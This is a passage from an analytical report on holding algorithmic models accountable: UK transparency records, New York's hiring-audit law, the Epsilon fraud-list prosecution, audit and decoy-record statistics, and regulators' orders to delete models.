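Requiring UK departments to publish records produced far more of them than the template alone had. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 were less than a year old, which leaves about six from the standard's first two and a half years. The government began requiring records from central departments in March 2024, and by 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency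 for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every in-scope tool identified as of that March, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. A tool is in scope only if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Each department identifies its own tools, and outsiders have no separate list to check the records against. New York City's inventory of algorithmic tools has the same weakness, since it relies on agencies to report their own tools, as City & State (2026) noted.

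Police forces have been slower than government departments to submit records. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request showed that three of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales had done so by September 2024. Hampshire and Thames Valley submitted one record together, and West Midlands submitted another. The College of Policing has since told forces to complete a record for every relevant tool, but a speaker in the House of Lords pointed out in January 2026 that forces which refuse still break no law (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

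In June 2026 the government gave more details of a separate public registry of police AI. Forces will have to explain what each tool does, why they use it, what risks they found and how they reduced them, according to the factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Ministers expect every chief constable to take part, and they promise to act against those who don't. When they published the factsheet, they were still working out with police leaders what forces may withhold.

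### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. New York City sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

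The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not use a covered tool. The paper calls this "null compliance".

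In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not cover all of that software.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.83. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected them all and 1 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider that extreme case unlikely. When they assumed that the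 missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

About 16% of audit reports used test data instead of applicant records, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores at random. Random scores show roughly equal treatment whatever the tool does. Employers could also rely on data pooled from other companies, so a reader often couldn't tell whether an audit included any of the employer's own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process.

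The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city agency checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the state's auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

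Even a careful check of those 32 companies would have missed the worst offenders, the employers that had published no audit, because the agency took the names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but it deters few employers if nobody looks for violations. Publishing a bad ratio can also lead to a far more expensive discrimination suit.

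According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not study why so few people complain, or search for violators without first receiving a complaint. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations, though it is hard to know whether violations are widespread without searching for them. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

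The agency has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by another law firm, WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities and advises clients to inventory their hiring tools.

### Whether anyone decides differently

Counting cards, records and audits can't show whether anybody changed a decision after reading one. In the best test of datasheets, which was small, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a task and a deliberately troubling dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. As they thought aloud, those 11 raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the other 12. But they had nothing to lose by raising them, unlike an engineer whose employer has already promised the product to a customer.

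Weixin Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate rise in weekly downloads. So documentation can affect people's choices, but this result doesn't support a developer's hope that a card will restrain buyers.

The clearest changes followed tests that outsiders published. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three companies' face-analysis software by sex and skin colour. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Two companies that the first test had not covered still had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Because those two had no earlier measurements, the comparison at most suggests that publishing the results led to the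 improvements. Both studies named the companies and used one test for all of them, unlike New York's audits.

The evidence on records describing police tools is about what people expect from them. Zilka et al. (2023) interviewed people from UK policing and its technology suppliers, who thought the records could help forces learn from one another and waste less money if they were part of a wider effort to reflect on new tools. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how far its own records improve public understanding and trust. Neither study tested whether having to describe a tool led a force or department to drop it.

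New York's published audits changed one institution, because state auditors used them to show that the city's own checks were poor. There is much less evidence that employers or applicants acted on them. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Does a card instruct the misuser?

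Listing the harmful uses of a turnout model tells campaigns almost nothing new, even though a developer may worry about giving someone the idea. Any campaign that can find wavering voters can work out that it might discourage them. Trump's 2016 campaign had a "Deterrence" audience without getting the idea from a model card.

The worry is more serious when a card would include a method people could exploit. If a welfare agency published the exact cut-offs of its fraud model, some applicants would adjust their answers to stay below them. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* therefore allows exemptions for information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement or let people game a process.

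A developer can check whether a sentence on the model's card would give a competent reader any information they couldn't infer from the outcome the model predicts. "Police could treat people on this list as suspects" would not, so it belongs on the card. A ready-made formula for finding those people might give them new information, so it may need to be left out. Exemptions from publication are also risky, because the police force that judges whether releasing a detail would cause harm is the same one the detail would embarrass. It would be safer to give the regulator the full version and mark omissions in the public one.

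### Does a card give cover to a bad system?

This objection has better evidence behind it. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit that used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor graded tools against a set of standards, and the researchers found no case in which it had failed a tool.

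An accurate average can also hide disparities in individual jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed four million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Company researchers had earlier reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% failed it for Black applicants, even after a correction for multiple testing, and about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

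Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A tool recommends 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the first job, and 80 Black and 70 white applicants for the second. Pooled across both jobs, the rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92, but the ratio for the first job alone is 0.6. The higher rate for Black applicants in the second job doesn't help those who wanted only the first.

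An employer that publishes nothing is at least as hard to hold to account, because nobody can recalculate figures they have never seen. Bommasani and colleagues could check the company's result only because the company gave them its data under an agreement that it could not veto their findings. Developers can make a card harder to use as a defence by reporting results for each group and each decision, stating how many people's details are missing and leaving out any overall grade. On the Riverton card, a pass mark for the matching 24% figures would have hidden the row for voters under 30.

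## Finding misuse and withdrawing a model

The recall contact on the Riverton card is useful only once somebody notices that a holder is misusing the scores. In the cases below, the organisation that built the model or assembled the data was seldom the one that noticed the misuse.

| How it came to light | Field | Model or data | Delay before discovery | Did the developer find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
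| Leaked database | US election, 2016 | The "Deterrence" audience | About four years | No |
| Research panel that recorded ads | US election, 2016 | Facebook ads aimed by users' interests | None for the ads, over nine years for the turnout estimate | No |
| Emails disclosed in a lawsuit | Texas districts, 2011 | Turnout of Hispanic neighbourhoods | Under two years | No |
| Newspaper report | US voter targeting | Kogan's Facebook data and scores | About 18 months | No |
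| City watchdog | Policing, Chicago | Risk scores for individuals | Over seven years | No |
| Criminal investigation | Marketing, US | Epsilon's models of who answers mailings | About nine years | Staff knew and kept selling |
| Press reports | Payments, South Korea | A score for running out of money | About six years | No |
| Tip-off, then decoy names | Voter data, Alberta | The official list of voters | Four weeks from first tip to investigation | The election office traced the leak after a tip |

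These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because a case that nobody has found can't appear in the table.

In each of the eight cases, an outsider could get hold of a file, an email, an ad, an arrest report or a letter. Leaving people out produces no such evidence, and none of the cases is mainly about neglect. The best evidence of neglect in earlier sections, the gap in campaign contact between rich and poor, came from a national survey that asked people whether anybody had contacted them.

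An election office or a newspaper could do the same with a smaller survey. If it asks 400 randomly chosen people in each of two neighbourhoods, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 10 percentage points in the share of people campaigns contacted. The survey needs nothing from the campaigns, so it is one of the few checks they can't block. But people forget postcards, and the survey can't show whether scores caused the gap or, if they did, whose scores they were.

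### Epsilon's lists of people who answer letters

Epsilon, a marketing company based in Texas, sold lists of people likely to respond to its clients' mailings. Its models combined each client's records of who had bought or donated with those of other clients. It had about 2,000 clients at any time, and its database covered 100 million US households. Charities and people running prize frauds can both use such a list, since both are looking for people who will send money in response to a letter.

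In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Epsilon admitted that a unit bringing in about 1% of its revenue had sold lists of people to dozens of clients that the unit's staff knew were committing fraud. Staff called these clients "opportunistic" and the people on the lists, many of them elderly, "opportunity seekers". Between 2008 and 2017 the unit sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent schemes.

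One client mailed form letters to tens of thousands of people, each made to look like a personal message from a famous psychic. The unit took on this client in 2008 and dropped it only after a federal court ordered the client to stop in November 2014. In October 2015 an employee offered a prospective client a model built on the psychic scheme's list of victims. In February 2016 two employees used the same data while working on another model for fraudulent clients. Closing the account had done little for the victims, because their replies could still be used to train models.

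Epsilon also used data on the customers and members of legitimate businesses and charities to build lists for fraudulent clients, and it used those clients' records to improve the lists it built for everyone else.

At the trial of two Epsilon employees, prosecutors presented evidence that a client had bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, or about $109 each. Epsilon's own data showed that the scheme had defrauded more than 12,000 people over 20 times each, according to the US Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. A person who has paid once is more likely to pay again, so an accurate model will keep putting that person on the list.

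The unit signed its last known fraudulent client in spring 2017, after prosecutors had acted against several others. The client wanted to tell thousands of people that they had each won millions of dollars and only had to pay a small fee. An employee noted that it used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and that it claimed 178,000 customers although its name was less than 60 days old. "We have to be careful, but I think they will mail aggressively," the employee wrote. The unit sold it 5,000 names in May. In July the client said it had stopped mailing, and staff joked that it might be in jail. Soon afterwards it asked for more data, and the unit arranged a list of another 24,000 people.

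The US Postal Inspection Service investigated the case and probably reached Epsilon through its clients. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $127.5 million to victims and a criminal penalty of $22.5 million, $150 million in total. The penalty was below the sentencing guideline range of $30 million to $60 million because Epsilon had cooperated, but the company got no credit for voluntary disclosure. In May 2024 a jury convicted Robert Reger, a senior executive, and David Lytle, a sales manager. A judge later sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026) reported that both men had appealed and that judges questioned the conspiracy case against one of them.

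Another marketing company, KBM Group, agreed to pay $42 million over allegations similar to those against Epsilon, according to the US Department of Justice.

The criminal case depended on what Epsilon's staff knew. They had seen the letters, which could not have been true because they told thousands of people that they had won the same prize. Prosecutors would have found it harder to charge a company that never asked what its clients were sending, so a seller of scores has some legal reason not to ask, although US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

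Epsilon's agreement removed that reason for one company. For 30 months, Epsilon had to check clients against public enforcement records, review what they planned to send and, where feasible, verify that they had sent what it reviewed. A seller of turnout or credit scores could adopt the same checks. Outsiders cannot tell how well the checks worked at Epsilon, because its compliance reports are confidential and the government decided that an independent monitor was unnecessary.

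### What a random audit can miss

Most sellers see nothing of what a buyer does with a list, so they have to go and check. Suppose a company licenses turnout scores to 400 organisations, 8 of them misuse the scores, and the company audits 50 chosen at random. Each misuser escapes if it is among the 350 organisations that the company doesn't visit. The chance that all 8 escape is

(350/400) × (349/399) × … × (343/393) = 0.34

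The chance that 50 audits find no misuse is about one in three. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 8, the company would have to audit 124 organisations. Both figures assume that auditors always recognise misuse. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that 50 audits find nothing rises to 60%.

Now suppose that the company doesn't know how many licensees misuse the scores, and its 50 audits are all clean. If a share r of licensees are misusers, the chance of 50 clean audits is about (1 − r)^50. This falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so the company can rule out only rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. About 20 of its 400 licensees could still be misusing the scores.

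If one licensee in eight is audited, deterring the high-cost lender in the earlier example would take a penalty of eight times its expected gain of $69,400, or $555,200, again assuming that every audit detects any misuse.

A company can find more misuse by auditing licensees that show warning signs, such as a new company name or a private mailbox. Suppose 40 of the 400 licensees show such signs, including 6 of the 8 misusers. Auditing all 40 catches those 6 and leaves ten audits for the other 360 licensees. Ten audits have only about a 5% chance of finding either of the last two misusers. Even if all ten are clean, the company can't rule out a misuse rate of 25% among those 360. It has to choose between catching misusers and measuring how many there are, and it should publish the results of targeted and random audits separately.

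### What each monitoring tool detects

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Query log | Bulk scoring, or scoring of people the user has no reason to contact | Anything done after the scores leave the developer's system |
| Decoy records | Which recipient leaked a list, and sometimes what a buyer sends | Copies that nobody outside ever sees |
| Audit | How a licensee chose people, if it kept the records | Licensees the auditor doesn't visit |
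| Complaint channel | Refusals, false messages, repeated police visits | Harm to people who don't know that anyone scored or skipped them |
| Incident database | Earlier failures of the same product | Cases that nobody has published |

A query log is most useful for finding misuse when the developer knows what a customer is supposed to do. A civic group that registered to send reminders in one county has no reason to score voters in another state. But 21 queries can be enough to copy a simple model, and they would look like ordinary use.

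A decoy is an invented record that a supplier adds to a list so that it can recognise a copy. Elections Alberta, the Canadian province's election agency, puts a different set of decoy names in each recipient's copy of its voter list, the Western Standard reported. In spring 2026 an app from the Centurion Project, a separatist group, gave its users access to private information on nearly three million Albertans. The decoys in the app's database matched those in the copy that Elections Alberta had issued to the Republican Party of Alberta. The party was allowed to have the list but not to share it for this purpose.

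The decoy names identified the source quickly, but only after someone told the agency about the app. According to the Western Standard, the agency received a tip on 31 March but did not think it had enough evidence for a formal investigation. It began one after a second tip on 27 April and sent its first order to stop the next day. A complaint channel therefore works better if staff can search a suspicious copy for decoys, instead of expecting the person who complains to prove the leak.

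Tracing a leak of part of a list takes more decoys than tracing a leak of the whole list. If somebody leaks a random 1% of a list with ten decoys, the leaked part has about a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the supplier needs about 300. Two recipients can also compare their copies and delete every name that appears in only one. The supplier can make this harder by putting each decoy in several copies and giving each recipient a different combination.

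Sellers of mailing lists have long planted decoy addresses that they control, so that they receive whatever a buyer sends. If a list includes scores, decoys could also show whom a campaign skips. Suppose an election office plants ten decoys that score 0.5 and ten that score 0.1. If all of the first ten get a postcard and none of the others do, the campaign's cut-off is probably between the two scores. The decoys need to be in the official voter file, because a campaign that matches a seller's scores to that file would drop any name that isn't there.

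Incident databases collect published reports of harm, so they are more useful to buyers than to investigators. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 433*, on Chicago's list of people at risk, dates the incident to August 2012, but the earliest of its nine reports is from 2016. A city considering similar software could still learn a lot from the database in an hour, since it also has entries on PredPol and the Pasco County sheriff's programme.

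### Cutting off access and recalling copies

A developer that answers queries can withdraw a model in seconds by closing the account. Once a list has left the developer's system, the developer first has to find everyone who holds a copy. In Alberta, Global News reported, a judge barred the Centurion Project from using the voter list. The order also gave the project and the Republican Party four days to identify everyone they had given the list to or allowed to see it. Elections Alberta then sent 566 cease-and-desist letters, and 21 of the recipients had full copies. rdnewsNOW's *Scope of access to leaked Alberta voter list may be incomplete* (2026) reported that the agency suspected the group had not named everyone.

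The agency had the law on its side, a court order within days and a publicly visible app, yet it could not establish who held the data. A company recalling a score list from private customers would usually have less to work with. If it sold the list to 50 buyers, and each holder passed it on to an average of 0.3 others, there would be about 71 holders (50 / (1 − 0.3)), and the company's register would be missing about 21 of them. It could write to the 50 buyers and require them to name the others, but it would have to rely on their honesty. Elections Alberta said in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* that under current law it could not prevent unauthorised use of a list it had lawfully given to a party.

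Deleting all the records at once can make it harder to compensate victims. Epsilon's agreement gave a claims administrator full access to its records, and the compensation programme returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people. Many of them would have been hard to find without records of who was on which list. A developer should give a sealed copy of the scores, contact lists and logs to a regulator or court before telling everyone to delete theirs. Because the copy identifies people who answer scam letters, it could also be misused and should be deleted by a set date.

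Recall also has to cover records that other organisations made from the scores. Closing the Chicago police department's programme did not remove the scores from old arrest reports. The department would have had to tell each agency that received the reports to disregard the scores and review any decision that relied on them.

Withdrawing a model from everyone is a much bigger step than cutting off one licensee. If 8 of 400 organisations misuse turnout scores, the other 392 may be using them to remind people to vote, and the misusers can probably build a replacement more easily than a small civic group can. Cutting off the 8 is better as long as the developer can identify them. Full withdrawal makes sense when the score itself causes the harm, such as by badly underestimating one group's turnout, or when the developer can't tell good users from bad. The developer should write these conditions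 into its contracts before the first sale, because during a scandal it will also be thinking about its revenue.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model as well as the data used to train it, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as arguing that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. If companies had to delete only the data, they would keep most of its commercial value in the trained model.

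The FTC first issued such an order in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt by then. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage app maker, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had allegedly developed from users' pictures without proper consent, as JD Supra describes. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission.

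In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to flag suspected shoplifters and had wrongly accused customers. It required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. The case went beyond improper data collection, and the order is the closest precedent for withdrawing a model over harm its user caused.

There is little public evidence on whether companies comply with orders to delete models. Under the Everalbum order, the regulator relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Facebook had relied on a similar assurance from Cambridge Analytica. A false statement to a regulator carries heavier penalties than one to a business partner, but someone still has to discover that it is false. A regulator could save the old model's predictions for a few thousand test records and compare them with those of whatever the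 company uses next. If the two sets agree to four decimal places, the company has probably kept a copy.

An order may also have to cover several models. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that companies often train many models on one dataset and feed the output of one model into others. Epsilon's models worked this way, and data on the psychic scheme's victims helped train models for other clients. Yet Epsilon's agreement with prosecutors did not require it to delete those models or the data from fraudulent clients. Epsilon closed the unit, but its other models could still have benefited from that data.

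South Korea has ordered the destruction of a score similar to those in the earlier sections. In 2018 the payment app Kakao Pay sent three batches of user data to the Chinese payment company Alipay to help build the scoring model. The data included users' balances and how often they had recently made payments. Kakao Pay then sent data on about 40 million users every day from June 2019 to May 2024. Alipay used the data to estimate whether each person would have enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store. It scored all of Kakao Pay's users, although fewer than a fifth had Apple devices.

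South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered Alipay to destroy the model and fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about ten US cents per person affected. Its announcement included no procedure for checking that Alipay had obeyed. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reported that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions on Kakao Pay in June 2026. The judges held that users who agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the scoring.

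Most of these orders depend on the company having obtained its data improperly. Orders on that basis would not cover a turnout model trained on a lawfully obtained voter file, even if a campaign used it to keep people from voting. The FTC may also be losing interest in this remedy. Law360 reported that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms is seen as among "the more extreme measures", although he did not rule it out.
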